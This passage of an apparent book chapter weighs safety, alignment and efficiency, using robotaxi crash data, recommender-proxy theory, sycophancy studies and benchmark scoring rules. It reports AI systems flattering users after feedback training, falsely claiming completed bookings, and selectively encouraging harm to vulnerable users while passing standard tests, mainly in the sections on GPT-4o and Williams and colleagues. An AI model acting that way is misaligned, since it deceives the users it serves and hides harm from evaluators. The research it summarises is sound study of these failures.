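Rear-end crashes are a better test, since they are the harm that excessive caution should cause. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a car may be hit from behind if it brakes harder or earlier than the drivers around it expect. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Their data end before the change in style, so even the deferential cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers, though they may still have been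 hit more often than bolder cars would have been.

Jang's results leave open the possibility that cautious driving contributes to some crashes by making cars stop unexpectedly. The driverless car was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of those cars were probably waiting sensibly for a gap, and others may have stopped where nobody expected it. These percentages don't show how many did each.

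### Whether the new style changed the crash rate

Waymo has apparently not published a comparison of its cars before and after the change, and no independent one seems to exist. The IIHS data stop too early, and Waymo's totals combine the two driving styles. But Waymo updates its totals every few months, so a rough check is possible by subtracting an old total from a new one to get the crashes in between. The earlier total here is Waymo's figure for its first 127 million miles, which run to September 2025 according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

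| Measure | To September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: miles driven | 38.8 million | 43.6 million |
| San Francisco: injury crashes | about 34 | about 21 |
| San Francisco: injury crashes per million miles | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| San Francisco: human rate on the same streets | 7.91 | about 5.6 |
| All cities: crashes that injured a pedestrian | 4 | 3 |
| All cities: number expected of human drivers | 51 | 42 |
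| All cities: front-to-rear crashes with an injury | 44 | 44 |
| All cities: number expected of human drivers | 76 | 93 |

Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco fell by 45%, but this may not be due to assertive driving. The human rate for the added miles was also 29% lower, which suggests that Waymo was doing more of its driving on safer streets. Relative to human drivers, the improvement is about 23%, and with so few crashes that could easily be chance. The same goes for the improvement in front-to-rear crashes.

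A rolling start would be expected to endanger pedestrians in particular. Three injury crashes in nine months is reassuring, but a count that small is compatible with anything from a tenth of the earlier rate to nearly four times it. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the earlier period includes several months of assertive driving, the later one adds Atlanta, and Waymo was changing its software in other ways throughout. The figures show no sign that assertive driving made the streets more dangerous, but they are too sparse to rule it out. Waymo could settle the question by randomly assigning the two styles to cars in the same districts during the same weeks.

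### Harms without a collision

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car, because the police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. It therefore leaves out a cyclist who falls while swerving around a stalled taxi, or a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind one.

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. The fault, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), was that the cars would slow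 or stop for the bus and then keep going. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025, recalled about 3,000 vehicles and said that its cars now handled buses better than human drivers did. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes one from the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth driver passed. The worker answered "No", the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and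 the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt, so crash rates do not include the episode.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which lends some support to Waymo's claim to do better than people but also shows that this can be a low standard. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation.

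Stopping can do harm too. In December 2025 a fire cut the power in parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. One car waiting at a dead signal is a nuisance, but every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so they all failed in the same way that evening. Human drivers vary, and most treat a dead signal as a stop sign. A developer who tested one car at a dark junction would have recorded a safe stop and missed the danger of many cars stalling at once.

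On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, traffic cones and flashing lights. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It demanded that developers work on the problem at once, arranged meetings to hear their solutions and threatened enforcement. It is also developing national performance standards for automated cars, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

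The letter did not name Waymo or give a number of incidents, so nobody can weigh this harm against the benefit in the crash record. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have. Delays to ambulances and fire engines would have to cause harm on that scale to cancel the benefit. I doubt they have, but the fleet is growing quickly, and no one is required to publish the figure needed to check.

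### Sorting the failures by cause

More caution would help with some of these failures and make others worse. The table sorts them by probable cause, along with three more that HeadTopics reports: a flooded road, closed construction zones and a collision with a child.

| Case | What happened | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Double-parked car | The Waymo waited behind it for minutes | Too much caution |
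| San Francisco power cut | Cars stalled at dark signals | Too much caution, in the whole fleet at once |
| Crosswalk | The car accelerated just behind a pedestrian | Too little caution |
| Flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026 | The car detected that the water might be too deep, slowed, and drove in | Too little caution |
| Girl of nine near a school, January 2026 | She stepped out from a line of traffic and a car travelling at about 17 mph hit her, causing minor injuries | Disputed, possibly too little caution |
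| Illegal U-turn | The car ignored a sign | Failure to recognise authority |
| School buses | Cars stopped, then drove on | Failure to recognise authority, once with a human's help |
| Construction zones, 13 entries in five weeks | Cars drove into closed lanes, once past a ramp closure sign | Failure to recognise authority |
| Emergency scenes | Cars drove in, or stood in the way | Failure to recognise authority or intent |

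The collision with the girl is the hardest to classify. The car was travelling well below the 25 mph limit, and NHTSA is investigating whether it should have been more careful near a school at drop-off time. Once its brakes engage, a car that slows at 7 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 2 metres from 12 mph. Slowing down outside schools for half an hour each morning would delay passengers only a little, and the crash record gives no reason to give up this sort of caution.

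No general level of caution fixes recognition failures. A car that doesn't understand that it has reached a fire will drive over the hoses if it is bold, or stop, perhaps in the path of the next engine, if it is timid. NHTSA's letter describes both failures. Wilkins blames the new assertiveness for a Waymo that drove through a red light into a police standoff, another that killed a cat and a third that struck a dog, but offers no evidence of a connection. A deferential car that missed the same cues could have ended up in the same standoff.

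To cross a double yellow line and pass a stopped truck safely, a car has to tell whether the truck is unloading or waiting at a red light, and check that the other lane is clear. Getting better at passing trucks therefore took more than a reduction in caution. A car needs less caution once it can make these judgments, but until then it should keep waiting. More caution makes a street safer where the danger comes from speed or closeness, as it does near a school, but can make it more dangerous where other people need the car to move.

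### What the record implies for the four views

Supporters of pricing can defend crossing the yellow line with arithmetic. Suppose the truck will block the lane for another five minutes and 20 people are waiting behind it. Passing would save them 100 minutes in total. The federal prices for a death and an hour of travel equate one death to about 630,000 hours, so passing is worthwhile if the chance of killing someone is below about 1 in 380,000, ignoring lesser injuries. For a lone passenger with nobody behind, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 7.6 million. By this reasoning, which is close to Ludwick's, a car should take more risk when it is holding up a queue. But Waymo publishes data on crashes and not on delays, so outsiders cannot work out what trade-off between the two it has accepted. The calculation would also have to include the delay to the ambulance, which Waymo's passengers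 don't bear.

The school bus seems the ideal case for a limit because the rule is clear, a camera on the bus can check compliance, and the harm is to children. Weighing the risk against the delay gives the same answer. If three people each wait 30 seconds, driving on is worthwhile only if the chance of killing a child is below about 1 in 25 million, and no sensible designer would assume that while children are boarding. The limit failed in January because it depended on somebody's judgement that the object ahead was a school bus with its signals on, and one wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan lifted it. A more robust rule would keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors and the remote worker disagreed. This would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus, which is the kind of obstruction that led Waymo to change its driving style. Some limits should give way, though,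 because a policy that could never cross the yellow line would block the street while obeying the rule.

The record best supports the view that better models would remove most of the conflict. A car that understood flares, stop arms and closure signs would harm fewer people and waste less time, and the largest group of failures in the table comes from misunderstanding signals like these. Such a car would need a broader model than the one that helped robots through a dining hall, because knowing that a firefighter is in charge of the street is more useful than predicting where she will walk. Consulting a person does not guarantee a correct interpretation either, as the remote worker's mistake shows.

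The evidence is mixed for the theory that people's reactions decide how safe a policy is. Drivers do cut in front of cars that always yield, and Waymo's more assertive driving partly removes the reward for doing so. But Waymo's injury rates stayed far below those of human drivers under both styles, so any advantage people took of the deferential cars did not cancel out the safety benefit. The theory is better at explaining delays, which Waymo gave as its reason for the change. It also explains why the bus was hard to prepare for, since a test track with law-abiding drivers would not have included four people driving past the bus while the Waymo stood still.

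## Whose goals should the policy serve?

A policy on a phone can face as many competing demands as the robotaxi did from passengers, pedestrians and ambulance crews. For example, a student's video feed might offer her another clip at one in the morning. The company that runs the feed earns money if she watches. She wants to watch, but at breakfast she will wish she had gone to sleep. The clip mocks one of her classmates, who would rather nobody saw it.

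Playing the clip serves the company and the student's wish at that moment, while stopping for the night would protect her sleep. Safety therefore conflicts with alignment if alignment means following her wish at that moment. If it means doing what she would endorse on reflection, stopping is both safer and better aligned, and it conflicts only with the company's revenue and a passing wish. The classmate's case is different, because the student may still be glad the next day that she watched. In that case, serving her harms him, even if the policy understands her wishes perfectly.

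### Why clicks outnumber considered judgements

The company learns within seconds whether the student watched the clip. It has to ask her to find out what she thinks of the clip the next morning, and most people ignore surveys. Suppose a feed shows a million people 200 clips each a day and asks one person in a thousand for a considered opinion. If a tenth of them answer, the company collects 200 million viewing records and 100 opinions.

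*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter ranked tweets in April 2023. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet or spend two minutes on it. Platforms rarely have data on what users say they want, so they still mainly optimize for engagement. Chatbot companies have a similar source of easy-to-collect data in the thumbs-up button.

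Collecting more clicks reduces random error, so a policy trained on 200 million clicks learns very precisely what people click on. But more clicks don't reduce the difference between what people click on and what they would choose after thinking about it.

### What happens to the goods a proxy leaves out

An incomplete proxy can serve people well for a while, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how the benefit can end. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and her utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so a state of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. She gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

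Suppose a feed affects two goods, clicks and well-being, and total value is their sum. Because people's attention is limited, clicks² + well-being² can be at most 100. The robot's proxy counts only clicks.

| Stage | Clicks | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.80 | 9.60 | 12.40 |
| Early | 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| Best for people | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Later | 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
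| Back to the starting value | 9.60 | 2.80 | 12.40 |
| Best for the proxy | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The first 3.2 extra clicks lower well-being by 1.6 units, which is a good trade-off, but the last 0.4 lower it by 2.8. The robot makes both trade-offs because its score gives no weight to well-being, and a company that looked only at clicks would see steady improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Here the minimum is zero, so the loss is modest. Their main theorem covers worlds where omitted attributes can fall much further, and it requires the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* to be compact for every *u*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad, as happens when each good brings diminishing returns.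 Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, they prove that if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy lets a robot raise its score to the limit without always ending in disaster.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value eventually fell below its starting point whichever two of these the designers put in the proxy.

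The theorem doesn't predict how soon the harm arrives. In the table, a company that stopped at 8 clicks would leave people better off than before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises. The model also omits the fact that users of real feeds leave if they become miserable enough. Reviewers questioned how far the results apply to current systems, according to the summary in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

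A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, rewarding a means to a goal even slightly can lead a policy to collect that reward forever and never pursue the goal. Similarly, a language app that gave points for opening lessons as well as for fluency might teach people to keep opening lessons without becoming fluent.

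### Three ways to repair the proxy

If the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. This protects well-being in the example, but it leaves the robot nothing to do, since every extra click would use attention that well-being depends on. This approach helps only when resources are being wasted. It also requires the robot to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed.

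A person can instead keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the value gained per unit of scarce resource spent on it. In the example this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.18 for clicks and 0.05 for well-being, so the person should let the robot pursue clicks. By the time there are 8 clicks, the figures are 0.06 and 0.08, and she should already have switched the robot to well-being. Always putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy guarantees improvement until the sensitivities are nearly equal, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. If the robot might destroy one good for an infinitesimal gain in another, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off at once.

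If each attribute has diminishing returns, combining the two ideas reaches the best possible state. In each round, the robot trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and leaves the others unchanged. But the person needs to know how much she currently values each attribute, which takes the kind of slow, considered judgement that clicks were used to replace.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

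Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated wishes on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

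The table gives the difference that the engagement ranking made, in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers typically spread around their average.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent first |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author's anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger (political tweets) | +0.37 |
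| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so Twitter could not tell from time spent that people would rather not see the political tweets the ranking chose. The effect on stated wishes is small, though, and for tweets in general the ranking did slightly better than showing the newest.

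The researchers then ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference spared readers some anger but did little for the people the tweets attacked. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets greatly reduced the hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. It gave some weight to the targets of hostile tweets while still putting readers' stated preferences first.

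Stated preference is also a proxy, though probably a better one, because a quick answer about the fifteenth tweet in a survey involves little reflection. The choice was also narrow, because engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets. It is uncertain whether any of this changes people lastingly. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranking algorithms did not significantly affect hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

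### The update that pleased too much

Chatbots can gain approval as easily as feeds gain clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

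The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It trains its models on a weighted mixture of signals, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the rest even if nobody decides that honesty matters less.

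Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

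### Does flattery distort people's judgement?

A flattering assistant may harm people who are not in the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

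Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or a more candid one. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sycophantic assistant was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Nobody could check who was to blame in these quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, but the assistant took their side without knowing whether this was the case.

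Flattery can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly, if she doesn't realise that the assistant is choosing evidence to suit her. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even. Participants made a guess, saw another example from an assistant, and guessed again. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes more confident, although the example fits the true rule equally well. A random example such as 4, 18, 6 would show her the mistake.

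In mathematical terms, she starts with a belief p(h | d₀) about each hypothesis *h*, given the first example d₀, and picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to these beliefs. The assistant then draws its example d₁ from p(d | h*) instead of from reality. Averaged over the guesses and examples,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

so a large group of such people gets no closer to the truth, while each person grows more confident in whatever she happened to guess.

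In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose. People who used an assistant told to praise them did no worse than the GPT-5.1 group, at 11.8%, so praise alone doesn't explain the low rate. The task favours random examples because the rule is broader than the guess people tend to make, and many everyday questions aren't like that.

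*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give away and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an assistant. The assistant was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversation brought opposing groups' decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and in tasks with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the conversation would drive people further apart.

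These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering assistant with none. A flattering assistant can tell people enough to help them decide better than they would alone, but not as well as they would with a candid one. Most of the evidence fitted this account when Conlon and Schwardmann made their assistant more sycophantic. Its moderating effect shrank, though it still didn't push people further apart than they were when deciding alone. Mistakes about a quarrel may also be harder to correct with information than mistakes about an investment.

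### What people reward

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the sycophantic assistant more, rated its replies more highly and were more eager to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants thought the more sycophantic version of an assistant was less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already flattered them about as much as they liked.

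*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policies with one of the versions, and 198 others used one to improve their emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one without special instructions.

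A company that chose between these versions by customer ratings would therefore reject the one that best withstood pressure. Yet in a survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. The accurate version's users also gained little measurable benefit in the study. They did not write significantly better emails, and they changed their opinions about as often as everyone else, though they were more likely than the ordinary version's users to become less sure of their views.

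### Manipulation learned from a thumbs-up

Training that rewards approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users asked it to book a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users approved of this.

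Most real people would not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, gave them harmful encouragement, and behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

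The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

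No real people took part, and the researchers built the situations so that harmful behavior would earn approval. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. The booking example needs the fewest assumptions, since almost anyone, gullible or not, would thank an assistant for a booking they had no reason to doubt.

### When the judges disagree

Developers can ask paid raters to judge replies instead of relying on users' approval, but the raters bring their own values. The raters in the Safe RLHF project, for example, often disagreed about safety. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied safety labels from people of varied backgrounds and found that the labels contradict one another. The usual ways of combining the labels don't remove the contradictions, and they erase differences that appear only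 when two of a rater's characteristics are considered together.

Suppose that 80% of older women and younger men consider a reply unsafe, but only 20% of younger women and older men do. If the four groups are equally large, half of each sex and half of each age group object. A developer who checked for differences by sex and then by age would find none, even though the four groups disagree sharply. Yang and colleagues suggest measures from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, because these can show how much worse a minority fares under a given rule.

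Even when everyone agrees on a goal, training for it may change other goals too. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to strengthen or weaken one value at a time, such as security or the pursuit of pleasure, in four language models. They compared each model's judgements before and after the change on 9,002 test cases, held out from a dataset they had built of 29,568 combinations of a situation, a value and an action. Other values also shifted, and conformity, tradition and security were often among those that moved most closely with the rest. A bank that trained its assistant to care more about security might therefore also make it more conventional.

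Interventions with similar effects on the intended value differed in how strongly they made other values move together. In one training run meant to make a small model care less about power, the intended change fell slightly, from 0.120 at a middle stage to 0.109 at the end. Over the same period the side effects grew, and the score for values moving together rose from 0.126 to 0.158. A high score isn't harmful in itself, since some of the accompanying changes may be welcome, but a developer who tested only the intended value would miss them.

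### Letting people choose and protecting them

A user generally knows more about her own life than a developer does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who said its constant validation had encouraged isolation or left them demotivated once they saw through it. Others valued the same behaviour as emotional support during a hard time, or as a chance to explore ideas without being judged. One default cannot suit both groups. OpenAI acknowledged this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, citing its 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

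People who favour deference also distrust anyone who claims to know a user's real interests. A company that profits from long conversations can easily persuade itself that they are good for people. Williams and colleagues found a similar rationalization in models they trained. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, that reasoning almost always justified their harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

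The argument for protecting users is that people can't choose well about things they can't see. The traveller with no booking is satisfied until she reaches the airport, just as the shoppers who rated two chatbots equally were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. Warning people is not enough. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply swayed both groups about equally. Training on clicks or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours what a user wants now over what she would want tomorrow, so it isn't a neutral way of respecting choice either.

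Much of this dispute disappears if users can make some choices in advance. On a Sunday afternoon, the student could tell her feed to stop at midnight, or tell her assistant to criticise her essays even when she argues back. The feed would then protect her longer-term interests by following her own instructions. She should be able to change her mind, but if changes took effect the next day, she would not undo a considered decision on impulse when tired. Someone recently bereaved could instead ask for sympathy and no criticism.

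Choices a user made in advance don't justify deceiving them about facts. Nobody can meaningfully agree to a false booking confirmation while believing it is true, so a developer should not let users' approval outweigh accuracy in such cases, even if users rate the false confirmation more highly.

The student's settings are also not enough to protect her classmate. She may choose to lose sleep over the clip, but he never agreed to let the feed spread it. Protecting him takes a limit, or a weight on harm to others, that she cannot switch off. People will disagree about where to set either one, as the safety raters did. The students who enjoy such clips will probably outnumber those who appear in them, so a simple majority of users is a poor way to decide how much protection he should have.

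## Scoring rules that combine safety, alignment and efficiency

Once the company behind the student's feed has decided how much protection her classmate deserves, it still has to choose which version to release. Suppose it has tested three versions and given each three scores from 0 to 1, for how rarely it harms anyone, how often users endorse its choices on reflection, and how much useful viewing it provides for its running costs.

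| Version | Safety | Alignment | Efficiency | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.933 | 0.800 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.930 | 0.804 |
| Guarded | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.880 | 0.673 |

Obliging has the highest average score and Balanced the highest product. If the company requires a safety score of at least 0.95 and ranks the versions that pass by the other two measures, Guarded wins because it is the only one that passes. Because no version dominates another, the winner depends on the scoring rule.

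### What each rule assumes

A plain average gives a point of safety the same weight as a point of efficiency. If safety counts *w* times as much as each of the other measures, Obliging wins when *w* is below about 1.08, Balanced wins between there and 3.5, and Guarded wins above 3.5. Raising the safety weight about 8% above equal weighting changes the winner, so a company that publishes an average should also report how far its weights can move before the ranking changes.

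Multiplying the scores penalizes imbalance, and a zero on any measure makes the total zero. But the less efficient a policy is, the less extra efficiency it needs to offset a given loss of safety. A policy that scores 0.8 on both needs about 0.02 more efficiency to offset a 0.02 loss of safety, while one with the same safety but an efficiency of 0.4 needs only about 0.01. People in the policy's way have no reason to accept this. Rare disasters also barely change the product. A taxi that crashes on one trip in 10,000 has a safety score of 0.9999, and one that crashes a tenth as often has 0.99999, so the more dangerous taxi scores higher overall if it is 0.01% more efficient.

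The winner under a safety threshold depends on where the threshold is set. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 lets Balanced pass, and Balanced then beats Guarded on the other two measures. At 0.75, Obliging wins. Chance also matters, because the company only estimates safety from a sample. If Balanced is truly safe in 93% of runs, it has about a 29% chance of being safe in at least 95 of 100 test runs, which would let it pass the 0.95 threshold and win. A company that wants to be confident that a policy that passes meets the threshold has to run more tests or require a margin above it.

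The company can also report the whole frontier and measure its size by the hypervolume. It first picks a reference point, the worst outcome worth counting. Each policy dominates a box of outcomes between that point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the volume that all the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. From a reference point of (0, 0, 0), a single policy's hypervolume is the product of its scores. The three versions together cover 0.953. Removing Obliging would reduce this by 0.108, removing Guarded by 0.041 and removing Balanced by only 0.024, although Balanced has the highest product. If the company raises the reference point for safety to 0.90, Obliging adds nothing.

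Hypervolume is most useful for comparing two training methods that each produce a range of policies, since a larger volume suggests that the frontier has moved outward. It does not determine which policy to release, and it can grow when a method adds an extreme policy that nobody would use.

### NAVSIM multiplies safety checks by an average

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for driving policies. The policy sees camera images from a recorded moment of real driving and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

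NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely have achieved. TTC is 1 unless the car reaches a point where it would soon collide if it kept its speed and heading, and C is 1 if the ride is smooth.

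A collision with a pedestrian therefore reduces the score to zero, however quickly the car would have arrived. Within the average, though, safety and progress can offset each other. A car that makes full progress but leaves too small a time margin scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a car that stays put when it had room to move. The weights seem to matter little among similar policies. The top three of the 143 teams in a 2024 competition stayed the same when the organisers weighted progress, time margin and comfort equally.

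*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy that scores higher than the human drivers. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100 and adds WA-JEPA, another policy from the paper's comparison.

| Driver | No collision caused | On drivable area | Time margin | Comfort | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
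| Rao and colleagues' best policy | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 100 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| WA-JEPA | 99.5 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 100 | 85.0 | 91.8 |

The policy outscored the humans by making more progress, which was worth about 2.5 points, while doing worse on all three safety measures. Its collision score of 99.3 means it caused a crash in roughly 85 of the 12,146 scenes, or more if some crashes were with static objects. The human drivers caused none, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed every scene in which the human scored below 80. WA-JEPA caused fewer collisions than the winner but finished almost four points behind, mostly because it made less progress. A rule that required a collision score of at least 99.4 would have rejected the winner and kept WA-JEPA.

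At each moment, Rao and colleagues' policy generates 64 plans, estimates each one's score under the benchmark's formula and follows the plan with the highest estimate. The way the formula weighs progress against time margin therefore affects how the car drives. They also reported the best result from several evaluations on the test itself, which inflates any method's score. Even without this, small leads deserve little weight. In *NAVSIM*, three copies of one planner that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored between 83.3 and 84.4. That range is wider than the gap between the new policy and the humans.

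The formula leaves out some of the harms that mattered most for robotaxis. It doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind, so it cannot detect the crashes that excessive caution would be expected to cause. It doesn't account for traffic lights or stop signs, and other road users don't react to the car. The passenger's wishes appear only as an instruction to go left, right or straight. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the benchmark may need other ways of combining the measures.

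### A second version, and the mistakes it forgives

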